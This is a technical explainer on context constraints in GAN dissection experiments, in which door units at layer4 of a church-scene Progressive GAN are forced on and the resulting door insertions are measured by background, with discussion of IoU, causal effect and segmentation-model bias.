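# Context constraints on inserting objects into GAN-generated scenes

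## Scene generators and the units inside them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of photographs to produce new pictures of the same sort. Its units are single internal channels of numbers, and in some GANs, certain units correspond to recognisable objects. One unit is active wherever the picture will show a tree, and another wherever it will show a door. Setting a group of door units to a high value at one place in the picture can make a door appear there. Whether it does depends on what the scene contains at and around that place, and this dependence is the context constraint.

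Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, showed that context constrains where objects can be inserted, using a generator of church exteriors trained without labels for doors or trees. They picked the twenty units that best matched doors, chose two places in each of two generated pictures, and activated those units to the same values at each place. Three of the four attempts produced a new door, with a size and style that suited its surroundings. The fourth place was on a tree, and no door appeared there.

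### How a GAN learns without object labels

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, in which two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns the probability that $x$ is a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two play

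$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where the first average runs over training photographs and the second over generated images. Adjustments to $D$ push the total up, by raising its output on photographs and lowering it on generated images. Adjustments to $G$ push the total down, which they can do only by making $D$ err.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, the frequency of an image among the photographs divided by the sum of its frequencies among photographs and generated images. If some kind of picture is three times as common in the generator's output as in the photographs, the best discriminator gives it a one-quarter probability of being a photograph, and the generator gains by producing fewer such pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has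 its optimum where the two frequencies agree everywhere, but the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee this result for real networks.

The formula has no term for doors or skies, but it implies a reason to keep them apart. Almost no photographs of churches show a door in the sky, so the discriminator could identify images that do as generated. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) point out in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* that the discriminator serves as a training signal and is discarded after training. When someone switches on door units in a finished generator, no second network checks the result, so whatever keeps the door out of the tree must lie in the generator's own weights.

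The photographs come from LSUN, a very large dataset of scenes and objects. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) collected candidate pictures through an image search engine, asked people yes-or-no questions about whole images (is this a kitchen?), and used a classifier to label the pictures nobody had looked at. The labels give only the category of the whole image, not the location of objects such as doors or trees.

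### The church generator

The door experiment uses a Progressive GAN, a design that Karras and colleagues published in 2017. Training starts with 4-by-4-pixel images and adds layers in stages, doubling the resolution each time, so the network learns the large-scale structure of a scene before the detail. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), GANs of this general kind were the state of the art in image generation for a long time, and the church generator dates from that period.

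The finished network has 15 convolutional layers. Each layer has a grid of locations, with one number per unit at every location. The grid of numbers for one unit is that unit's featuremap. A convolution computes each new number from all the units in a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, which is 3 by 3 locations in most of this network. To double the resolution, the network copies each location into a 2 by 2 block. The table follows Bau and colleagues' 2020 description, and its last column is calculated by division.

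| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | Image pixels under one grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 × 4 | 512 | 64 × 64 |
| 3–4 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 32 × 32 |
| 5–6 | 16 × 16 | 512 | 16 × 16 |
| 7–8 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 8 × 8 |
| 9–10 | 64 × 64 | 128 | 4 × 4 |
| 11–12 | 128 × 128 | 64 | 2 × 2 |
| 13–14 | 256 × 256 | 32 | 1 × 1 |
| 15 | 256 × 256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1 × 1 |

The door units are in layer4. At that stage, a picture consists of 64 cells with 512 numbers each, or 32,768 in all. Switching on twenty units in one cell overwrites twenty of those numbers. Ten more convolutional layers then process the result before the last one converts it to colour. Nearly all of these layers mix neighbouring locations, so the surrounding cells can affect the altered cell at many steps.

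Bau and colleagues put the LSUN church collection at 1.26 million photographs, which appears to be too high by a factor of ten, since *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020) and *Sequential Flow Straightening for Generative Modeling* (2024) both count 126,227. The church generator was trained on fewer. Karras and colleagues trained a separate network for each LSUN category, using 100,000 images for every category except bedrooms and dogs, and added mirrored copies because they considered that a very limited amount. They judged that the generated pictures left a lot to be desired in semantic sense, including in which objects ought to be straight.

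Two later designs changed how the latent vector enters the generator. StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), starts every image from the same learned 4 by 4 grid. An extra network turns the latent vector into "styles" that rescale the units at each layer, and added random noise supplies fine detail such as the placement of individual hairs. StyleGAN2, introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), moved the rescaling into the convolution weights, which removed blob-shaped flaws from the images. It also dropped progressive growing.

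### Dissection: matching units to objects

In a layer of 512 units, researchers need a way to find the ones associated with doors. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for image classifiers, scoring hidden units by how well their activity lined up with labelled visual concepts. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied it to generators. Generated images have no labels, so a segmentation model, a separate trained network, assigned object classes to their pixels. The model can label 336 object classes, plus some parts of large objects and some materials.

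For one unit and one class, say doors, the procedure runs as follows. Generate a picture and record the unit's featuremap, which at layer4 is 8 by 8. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold $t$. Have the segmentation model mark every pixel that shows a door. Then compare the two marked regions over many pictures:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\wedge s_c(x)\,\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\vee s_c(x)\,\big|}$$

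Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, and $s_c(x)$ is the region of class $c$ in the picture $x = G(z)$. The numerator counts pixels in both regions, the denominator counts pixels in at least one, and the ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Each unit gets the label of the class that gives it the highest IoU.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that in one picture the unit's marked region covers 3,000 pixels, the door covers 2,000, and they share 1,000. The union is then 3,000 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 pixels and the ratio is 0.25. In a second picture the unit marks 1,000 pixels but there is no door. That adds nothing to the intersection and 1,000 to the union, so the score over both pictures is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.20. (Averaging the two pictures' separate ratios would give 0.125, but the formula adds up pixels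 before it divides.)

The threshold for counting a unit as active affects its score. In 2018 Bau and colleagues set it separately for each pair of unit and class, choosing the level that gave the most information about whether a pixel belonged to the class. In 2020 they used a simpler rule, counting a unit as active at the top one per cent of its values. This rule limits some scores, because a unit that marks one per cent of all pixels cannot score above 0.05 for a class that fills a fifth of them. Scores for small objects are also limited by cell size. If a unit marks one whole layer4 cell of 1,024 pixels and a door fills 300 of them, the score is at most 0.29.

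A good unit can therefore have a low IoU score. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, yet the tables it marked varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class with an IoU as low as 0.05, provided it also passed a pixel accuracy test.

GAN Dissection checked its threshold for labelling units against human judgement, using the 512 layer4 units of a living-room generator. Annotators wrote a word or two describing the image patches that most strongly activated each unit, and for 201 units at least half the descriptions agreed on the same word. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of these units, and a second group of raters accepted 149 of the labels, so the labels it does give are mostly sound. It gave no confident label to the other 47 units that made sense to people, in some cases because the segmentation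 model has no class for what they mark, such as the white bars of a letterboxed picture.

### Where the object units are

In two scene generators, object units were concentrated in the middle layers. Bau and colleagues found almost none in the first layer of a living-room generator, apart from two units that tended to match ceilings. Many appeared in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. A kitchen generator in the 2020 study showed a similar pattern, with a peak at layer5, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. A scene classifier examined in the same way had its object units in the last convolutional layers.

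The middle layers are a plausible place for object units. A generator turns a list of random numbers into coloured pixels, and in layers 4 to 6 each grid cell covers 32 or 16 pixels a side. At about that scale, it makes sense to settle that something is a door before settling its colour or the grain of its wood. This is an interpretation, and the layer-by-layer counts come from living rooms and kitchens. For churches, the *GAN Dissection* project page (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists individual layer4 units that draw trees (unit 365), domes (43), grass (14) and towers (276).

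The match between units and objects depends a good deal on training. In a bedroom generator, the number of object-matching units rose as training went on. When the discriminator also received a measure of how much the images in a batch varied, the range of objects, parts and materials with matching units at layer4 grew by more than 40 per cent.

A generator usually has many units for the same object. The living-room generator had 65 sofa units in layer4 alone. In the kitchen generator, a single window unit predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some large windows appeared when that unit was inactive. Other units can evidently produce windows too, which is a reason to work with groups of twenty units.

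### What the 2018 study set out to learn

Bau and colleagues observed that a well-trained GAN seems to have learned facts about its scenes, for instance that a door can appear on a building but not on a tree. They asked whether the network has internal variables for the objects people see or only produces pixel patterns, whether such variables cause the objects to appear or merely accompany them, and how the network represents relations between objects. On the project page, they ask more bluntly whether a computer composes a scene from objects it has learned or memorises an image and replays it.

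Let $r$ be all the numbers at layer4. The later layers compute the picture from $r$ alone, so $r$ must contain the information that there will be a door. It is unclear whether this information is spread over all 512 units or concentrated, so that the door at a given place depends mainly on a small set of units there and hardly at all on the rest. It would be fair to speak of door variables only in the second case.

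Dissection supports the second case but doesn't establish it, because a unit may be active wherever doors appear without helping to produce them. Bau and colleagues tested whether units produce objects by forcing them on and off and measuring how much of the object appeared or disappeared. Dissection is even less able to show relations between objects, because an IoU score compares one unit with one class and doesn't account for surroundings such as the wall around a door. Testing those relations requires inserting the same door in different surroundings.

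## How a door is inserted by switching on twenty units

To insert a door, a researcher pauses the generator after layer4, overwrites twenty of the numbers in one cell, and runs the remaining layers to finish the picture. The latent vector, the weights and all the other numbers at layer4 stay the same, so if the finished picture has a door that the original lacked, the twenty new values caused it.

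In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) uses "cause" only for events inside the network's computation, where overriding a unit's output changes the network's behaviour. He also explains that generators suit this kind of test better than classifiers because the researcher can look at the resulting picture. When a unit for hats was removed from a scene classifier, the classifier got worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites. This suggests that it relied on caps and helmets, but the evidence is circumstantial.

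### Overwriting part of layer4

The procedure splits the generator in two. The function $h$ stands for layers 1 to 4 and turns the latent vector into the layer4 numbers $r$. The function $f$ stands for layers 5 to 15 and turns $r$ into the image:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z).$$

Let $U$ be a set of units and $P$ a set of featuremap locations. The numbers to overwrite are $r_{U,P}$. Everything else goes under the label $r_{\overline{U,P}}$, which covers the other units at $P$ and all units at all other locations. Bau and colleagues then define three images:

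$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original:} \quad & x = f(r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \\
\text{ablation:} \quad & x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \\
\text{insertion:} \quad & x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $k$ is a list of fixed high values, one for each unit in $U$. For a single door, the steps are:

1. Draw a random latent vector $z$ and compute $r = h(z)$.
2. Pick one cell $P$ and take the twenty door units as $U$.
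3. Replace the twenty numbers $r_{U,P}$ with $k$, and keep the other 32,748 numbers.
4. Run $f$ on the altered numbers to get $x_i$.
5. Run $f$ again with zeros in place of $k$ to get $x_a$, and once with no change to get $x$.
6. Have the segmentation model mark the door pixels in each image, and compare the counts.

$P$ can also contain several cells. Bau and colleagues built the operation into GANpaint, an interactive program in which each button, such as "door" or "brick", stands for twenty units. A brush stroke switches those units on in the painted area, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing.

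Because $k$ is the same everywhere, the procedure can reveal the influence of context. If a door appears in one cell and not in another, the difference must come from the unforced numbers, because convolutions use the same weights at every location and position by itself matters only near the edge of the picture. The unforced numbers include 492 in the cell that receives the door signal, so a cell that was going to show sky keeps most of its original contents.

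Forcing a unit to the same value everywhere changes it more in some places than in others. Suppose a door unit has a value of 5 where the picture already has a door and 0 in the sky. Forcing it to 6 raises it by 1 at the door and by 6 in the sky.

### The constant k

In the 2018 study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, $k$ is the average activity of each unit where doors occur. The average is weighted by how much door there is. If $m_p(x)$ is the share of the image area under cell $p$ that shows a door, then

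$$k_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,p}\,[\,m_p(x)\, r_{u,p}\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,p}\,[\,m_p(x)\,]}.$$

Suppose a unit has the values 8, 4 and 1 in three cells. A door fills half of the first cell, a quarter of the second and none of the third, so the third has no weight. The weighted mean is (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.75, or about 6.7. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short record of an invited talk, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) describe $k$ more simply as the mean activation where doors are present.

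So each unit's value in $k$ is ordinary for a door but high compared with the unit's values across a whole picture, since most of a picture isn't door. $k$ also blends different kinds of door. If one unit is active for wooden doors and another for dark archways, $k$ gives both of them middling values, a combination that may be rare among the doors the generator makes without intervention.

Ablation sets units to zero, which is a cruder choice. A door unit may not normally output zero where there is no door, so ablation can push the unit into an unusual state as well as remove the door signal. Which replacement value to use is an open question in interpretability research more broadly. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a different way of disabling a component and reports theoretical and empirical advantages over other ablation methods for measuring the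 component's importance.

### Measuring the average causal effect

A set of units causes doors, on the definition in the 2018 study, if doors appear in $x_i$ and disappear from $x_a$. To turn this into a number, Bau and colleagues borrowed a standard measure from statistics, the average causal effect (ACE):

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

The term $s_c(x)$ marks where the segmentation model finds class $c$ in the image at $P$, and the averages run over many latent vectors and locations. The table gives an invented example with four single-cell trials. It lists how many of the 1,024 image pixels covered by each cell are door pixels.

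| Cell | Original | Units on | Units off | On minus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wall | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Existing door | 300 | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 75 | 225 | 15 | 210 |

The average causal effect is 225 − 15 = 210 pixels, or about 0.21 of a cell. This average doesn't show that switching on the units had no effect in two of the four cells. To study context, Bau and colleagues had to compute the effect separately for cells on buildings, trees, sky and so on.

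The second row also shows that the measure combines two effects. Of the 440 pixels, 200 come from enlarging a door that was already there and 240 from shrinking it. A set of units could therefore score well by removing doors, even if it seldom added one to a bare wall.

Raw effects understate the importance of rare objects. Doors take up little of a typical church picture, so even a large change in the number of doors changes few pixels. Bau and colleagues therefore divide $s_c$ by its average in unaltered images, $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]$. A normalised effect of 1 means that the difference between on and off equals the amount of the object normally present. In the example, the average for doors is 75 pixels, so the normalised effect is 210 / 75 = 2.8. If trees fill 300 pixels of an average cell and forcing the tree units on and off makes a difference of 300 pixels, the raw effect is larger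 than for doors, but the normalised effect is only 1.0.

All of these counts depend on the segmentation model, which is far from perfect. Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that its mean IoU on objects was 23.4 per cent. Comparing versions of the same picture helps, because if the model mistakes a dark window for a door in both versions, the error cancels. But errors introduced by the forcing itself remain, so if the altered layers produce a brown smear and the model labels it a door, the smear counts as a success.

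In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues found a related problem in a bedroom generator of an older design. Its distorted pictures caused the segmentation model to detect sky, ground and buildings in bedrooms. They scored each unit on the realism of the pictures in which it was most active, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Leaving out the units with poor scores removed the spurious labels. However, this filter only affects how units are labelled and does not check whether a particular inserted door looks like a door.

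### Choosing units by their effect

Overlap alone doesn't establish cause, so the 2018 study searched for the set of units with the largest average causal effect. Trying every set is infeasible because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose twenty units from 512.

The search replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 for each unit, which sets how far to force it. At the chosen locations, the weighted versions of ablation and insertion change the numbers as follows:

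$$\begin{aligned}
\text{partial ablation:} \quad & r_{u,P} \;\to\; (1-\alpha_u)\, r_{u,P} \\
\text{partial insertion:} \quad & r_{u,P} \;\to\; \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_{u,P}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a unit has the value 2 and its $k_u$ is 6. With a weight of 1, insertion sets the unit to 6 and ablation sets it to 0. With a weight of 0.5, insertion sets it to 4 and ablation sets it to 1. With a weight of 0, it stays at 2 in both cases, so it contributes nothing to the difference between the two pictures.

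The effect now varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can improve them in small steps. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2 .$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second is an L2 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it favours solutions that force fewer units and force them less strongly. After each step, the procedure sets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. It uses the same 512 weights for all images and locations, so the chosen units are specific to doors but not to any one church.

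The search starts each unit's weight at its dissection IoU for doors divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best-matching unit starts at 1. Gradient descent can then lower the weights of units that overlap with doors but turn out to have no effect.

An L2 penalty shrinks weights but seldom makes them exactly zero, so the search ends with a ranking in which many units keep a small weight. Bau and colleagues kept the top twenty and set the rest to zero. They fixed the number at twenty to compare different objects and generators on equal terms, so it isn't an estimate of how many door units the generator has. When they removed progressively larger sets of tree units, up to twenty, the trees kept shrinking.

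### Where the search looks for doors

Each step of the search needs some images and some cells in which to force the units. Most cells picked at random would be useless. A patch of sky, for example, has no door whether the units are on or off, whatever the weights are, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move. The same is true of grass and most trees. If only 6 of the 64 cells in a typical picture had a door or could gain one, more than nine in ten random trials would be wasted.

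Bau and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of two kinds of cell. Half already contain a door, and the search uses these to find which units make it disappear. The other half have no door but would gain one if all 512 units in the cell were set to their $k$ values, and the search uses these to find which units are enough to make the door appear. Most sky and grass cells meet neither condition and are left out.

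This shortcut would bias the results if the measurement also used it, because testing only cells where a door can appear would overstate how often insertion works. The evaluation instead measures insertion at single cells drawn uniformly from the whole image, and measures ablation by setting the units to zero across the entire image. A smaller bias remains because the units were selected for places where a door can appear, and a different set might be better at forcing a door into the sky.

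### The 2020 protocol

In a 2020 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Bau and colleagues returned to the experiment, dropped the search and simplified most of the other steps.

| | 2018 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of units | Top 20 by optimised weight | Top 20 by IoU with doors |
| Forced value | Mean activity where doors occur | Level each unit exceeds 1% of the time |
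| Places tested | Cells drawn uniformly at random | Every cell in 10,000 images |
| Measure | Door pixels with units on, minus units off | Newly created door pixels |

The 2020 selection is easier to reproduce, as it needs no training run and no choice of $\lambda$. But IoU scores each unit separately, and its top twenty could include near-duplicates or units with little effect on doors. The 2018 search evaluates units by their joint effect, so it can find a unit that overlaps poorly with doors but helps the others produce them. However, because it adjusts the weights using the segmentation model's output, it may favour units whose effects that model readily labels as doors.

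At least for trees, a unit's IoU is a usable guide to its causal effect in this layer. When Bau and colleagues set the twenty units with the highest tree IoU to zero in the church generator, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images, though nearly half of the tree area remained.

Both selection methods pick individual units to switch on, rather than mixtures of units, which makes sense only if single units are a good way to control objects. Bau's thesis tests this assumption in AlexNet, an image classifier. The units of its fifth layer matched 72 visual concepts, while random mixtures of those units, which carry the same information, matched only 18. This supports working with single units, though the evidence comes from a classifier rather than a GAN.

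The change in forced value is harder to judge, since the top-1% level may be above or below $k$. Suppose a unit is high only at doors. If doors take up 4 per cent of all locations, the top-1% level exceeds three quarters of the unit's values at doors, so forcing the unit to that level sends an unusually strong signal. If doors take up 0.5 per cent, the level is lower than any value the unit has at a door, and the signal is weak. A stronger signal could produce doors where a weaker one fails, so the share of places where a door can be inserted depends partly on this setting.

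Testing every cell gives about the same expected result as testing random cells, but with less noise. The 2020 experiment tested 64 cells in each of 10,000 images, or 640,000 insertions in all, enough to give even uncommon backgrounds a fair number of trials.

The two measures differ most where a door already exists. In the four-cell example, the 2020 count would be 400 new pixels on the wall, 200 at the existing door and none elsewhere, an average of 150. The average causal effect is 210, and the additional 60 comes from ablation. The 2020 count measures more directly where a door can be added. On bare wall, sky or tree, the two measures agree as long as there is no door there to remove.

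In both protocols, doors could appear on buildings but hardly ever in trees or sky, so the pattern is unlikely to result from one way of picking units or one forced value. However, the two experiments are not fully independent, because both used a Progressive GAN trained on churches, intervened on twenty units at layer4, and relied on the same segmentation model to recognise a door.

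## Where doors appear and where they do not

Doors cannot be added to most parts of a generated church picture. In 2018, Bau and colleagues published pictures of five generated churches with a yellow box around every cell where a door could be added, and most cells had no box.

### Results by background

Bau and colleagues grouped the insertions by what the picture showed at the forced cell beforehand, such as brick or sky, and averaged how much door appeared in each group. The 2020 averages come from 10,000 pictures; they did not report the number of pictures for 2018. They plotted the averages as bars, and in the text they ranked them without giving values.

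| What the cell showed before | 2018 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Among the best places for a door | The best place for a door |
| Brick | Among the best places for a door | No separate mention |
| Building in general | Accepts doors | Accepts doors easily |
| Tree | No door | Almost never a door |
| Sky | No door | Almost never a door |

The text doesn't rank windows against brick, or trees against sky.

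Bau and colleagues reported that an existing window is a particularly good location for a door, but they did not test why. A window already has a frame, a dark opening and masonry on either side, so turning it into a door may require less change than adding one to a blank wall.

Comparing backgrounds gives weaker evidence than testing a single cell, where only the forced values change. Bau and colleagues compared sky cells with wall cells, which also differ in height, texture and distance from the ground. They did not turn a patch of sky into wall while keeping the rest of the picture fixed. The low average for sky could therefore come from the sky in the cell or from the lack of masonry next to it. Similarly, a tree in front of a church porch and a tree at the edge of the picture fall into the same class, though their surroundings have little in common.

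### The same signal, different doors

Context also affects what the door looks like. The doors that Bau and colleagues added to their five churches differ in orientation, size, material and style, and each matches its building. In the examples on their project page, a big stone wall gets a heavy door facing left, while a little hut gets a small curtain door facing right.

The forced values are the same every time, so they can't account for these differences. The twenty units therefore supply something closer to a signal to put a door at that location than to one stored picture of a door, and the later layers determine the details from the rest of the scene.

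The evidence for this is a handful of published pictures. Bau and colleagues did not measure how well the doors match their buildings, for example by asking people to pair each new door with the church it came from. A door that fills one layer4 cell is also only 32 pixels wide, which is enough to show its colour and the slant of its frame but not much about its material. Still, the blending of nearby colours does not easily explain why one door faces left and another faces right.

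### One generator and one kind of object

Bau and colleagues measured how insertion varies with background only for doors, in a Progressive GAN trained on churches, with the units forced at layer4. For trees, they show examples but did not measure how often a tree appears on a wall, on grass or in the sky. In the examples, switching on the same set of tree units in several places produced different trees that suited their surroundings. In their numerical tests on conference rooms, kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms, they only removed objects.

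Doors may be an unusually favourable case for finding a strong constraint, because a door needs a wall, and in photographs of churches it almost always has one. A tree can stand in front of nearly anything, including a church or the sky, so tree units might add trees across much more of the picture. A chart for trees could therefore look quite different from the one for doors.

Bau and colleagues discuss inserting doors on buildings, windows, brick, trees and sky, but not on water, so a claim that the church generator won't put a door on a lake goes beyond their results. The generator does draw some water, since one of the classes they matched to its layer4 units is the lower part of a sea. Claims about door insertion in StyleGAN also go beyond their results. In his thesis, Bau altered learned rules in both Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, but he did this by editing weights, not by inserting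 doors and counting the results by background.

The finding is often stated more broadly than the measurements support. The project page by Bau and colleagues describes the network as understanding when it can and cannot compose objects, and the abstract of the 2020 paper describes adding objects that adapt to the context. Neither statement is limited to doors or churches. The broader claim may well be true, but the only evidence for it outside the door experiment is a set of examples.

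### Whether the segmentation model misses doors in the sky

The door counts come from a segmentation model, which may be unlikely to label anything in the sky as a door. If so, some of the constraint attributed to the generator would come from the segmentation model instead.

The model's low mean IoU on objects, 23.4 per cent, is a poor guide to this problem. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), who built the model, averaged the score over 335 classes in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, so a class that appears in 50 photographs counts as much as sky or wall. The same model labelled 77.1 per cent of pixels correctly. Neither figure is specific to doors, and both come from ordinary photographs, where doors appear in expected places.

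The model's design is a better reason for concern. It contains a pyramid pooling module, which uses summaries of the whole image and of large regions to help label each pixel. Zhao, Shi and colleagues introduced the module in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016) after an earlier network labelled a boat on a river as a car. They reasoned that a network with access to the whole scene should avoid this mistake, because cars are seldom over rivers. With the module, mean IoU on a standard scene dataset rose from 37.2 to 41.7 per cent. But a network with the module may also have learned that doors are seldom in the sky, and would then be less likely to recognise one there.

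Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a network of the same design on street photographs. Its IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 when the picture included a car and 0.40 when it didn't. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, so the researchers also erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with plausible background. Erasing the cars noticeably changed the sidewalk score in 22 per cent of cases. When they erased a plant from its pot, the network often relabelled the pot as a trash can.

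Other vision models have similar trouble with objects in unusual places. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) has examples in which an elephant is pasted into a living room and an object detector misses it at many positions. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), two segmentation models sometimes gave unfamiliar objects the label of a common class next to them, even when the two looked nothing alike. A segmentation model could label a door in the sky as "sky" in the same way.

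A segmentation model can also find an object but give it the wrong label. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained networks to outline land birds and water birds, and varied how often each kind of bird appeared against its usual background. One network labelled 5.7 per cent of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird when bird and background were unlinked in training, and 12.6 per cent when they matched in 95 per cent of training pictures. The share of bird pixels it missed altogether rose much less, from 2.6 to 4.0 per cent. If the segmentation model outlined a door in the sky but labelled it a window, the door count would be zero, just as if the model had missed the door.

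So the bias is plausible. How large would it have to be to explain the results? Let $o$ be the average number of door pixels that the model finds, and $q$ the share of real door pixels that it recognises against a given background. Leaving false alarms aside, the real number is

$$d = \frac{o}{q}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the model finds 400 door pixels per wall cell and 2 per sky cell. If it recognises 80 per cent of the door pixels in the wall cells but only 20 per cent in the sky cells, the real numbers are 500 and 10, so the sky figure is still a fiftieth of the wall figure. For the two to be equal, $q$ would have to be 0.004, which means the model would have to miss 99.6 per cent of the door pixels in the sky. An ordinary loss of accuracy therefore wouldn't explain the difference. A model that missed floating doors completely would explain it, and the elephant examples make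 that possibility hard to dismiss on arithmetic alone.

Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on the segmentation model. First, no new door is visible in the published example of an insertion on a tree. Second, Bau and colleagues write on the project page that switching on door units in the sky or on a tree will typically have no effect, which users of their painting program could check by eye.

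Context also affects how well people recognise objects. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed people computer-made rooms for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. People were less accurate when the object was lifted 25 centimetres into the air, and for small objects they did slightly worse than when the surroundings were blank. Comparing a picture before and after an insertion, with no time limit, is a much easier task. Any new object should stand out in a plain sky, but a small brown door among branches would be easier to miss, so inspection is more convincing for sky than for trees.

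Bau and colleagues also measured how much an insertion at layer4 changes the features in layer14, the last layer before the conversion to colour. The change was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees and sky. Since the final layer computes the colours from layer14 alone, the generator could not draw a door in the sky without changing layer14 there. A door also contrasts more with plain sky than with a stone wall, so one would expect a large change if the sky contained a door that the segmentation model had missed.

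This is the best reply to the objection, though it has limits. The feature measure registers any change, whether or not it looks like a door, and a smaller change is still a change. Some sky insertions could leave a faint smudge that neither the segmentation model nor a casual viewer would recognize as a door. But the smaller change makes it unlikely that the generator is drawing full-sized doors in the sky that the segmentation model fails to count.

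The opposite bias has received less attention. A model that relies on context may too easily label a dark patch on a wall as a door, which would inflate the results for buildings. Windows are the most prone to this error because a small change might be enough to switch their label. In the 2018 check of unit labels, Bau and colleagues found that many of the differences between the model's labels and people's were between neighbouring categories, such as "curtain" where people chose "window". Feature changes are less helpful here because they would be large for both a real door and a heavily altered window.

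A simple, direct test would be to cut doors out of generated churches, paste them into generated skies, trees and walls, and count how many the segmentation model detects on each background. This would give an estimate of $q$ for each background, although pasted edges might cause segmentation errors that doors drawn by the generator would not.

### What an average can hide

An average close to zero can still include some successes. Suppose 200,000 of the insertions fall on sky, and one in a thousand produces a door of 400 pixels. That makes 200 doors in the sky, but the average is only 0.4 pixels per cell, too small to see on a bar chart. The wording in the 2020 paper is consistent with such cases, since Bau and colleagues call it nearly impossible to add a door to trees or sky. In 2018 they had called it not possible.

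A high average is also ambiguous. An average gain of 100 door pixels per wall cell could mean that a quarter of the cells gained a 400-pixel door or that every cell gained a 100-pixel smear. The yellow boxes in the 2018 pictures suggest the first, since they mark particular cells that respond. Reporting the share of insertions that produce a door above some minimum size would distinguish these cases.

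Some of the gain in door pixels comes from enlarging existing doors. In one of the five churches, Bau and colleagues switched on the units where there was already a door, and that door became larger. New door pixels on a building therefore aren't always evidence that the generator added a door in a new place. This doesn't affect the contrast with open sky, where there is no door to enlarge.

Cells are also coarse. A cell at the roofline can be half sky and half tower, so its result partly reflects the class it wasn't assigned to. A few doors in the "sky" average might be at the top of a wall. The building class has the same problem on a larger scale, because it combines ground-level walls with roofs and spires, where a door would be nearly as implausible as in a tree.

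The two studies agree on the order of the backgrounds, but each tried only one signal strength per unit, so context might prevent a door in the sky altogether or might only raise the strength needed to produce one. As a toy example of the second possibility, suppose a door appears when the inserted signal plus the support from the surroundings exceeds 8. With a signal of 6, a wall that contributes 3 gets a door and a sky that contributes −4 doesn't. With a signal of 13, both do.

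Repeating the insertions at a range of strengths would show whether the generator never draws doors in some places or only needs stronger activation to draw them there. At very high strengths, however, the units' activations fall outside their range in normal pictures, so a door in the sky would be weak evidence of how the generator ordinarily composes a scene.

Both sets of measurements also come from forcing a single cell, so the surrounding cells have a good deal of influence. In the next layer, the forced cell becomes a 2 by 2 block. For a location inside that block, the 3 by 3 convolution takes four of its nine inputs from the forced cell and five from its neighbours. If the researcher forces a 3 by 3 patch of cells instead, all nine inputs at the middle cell contain the door signal.

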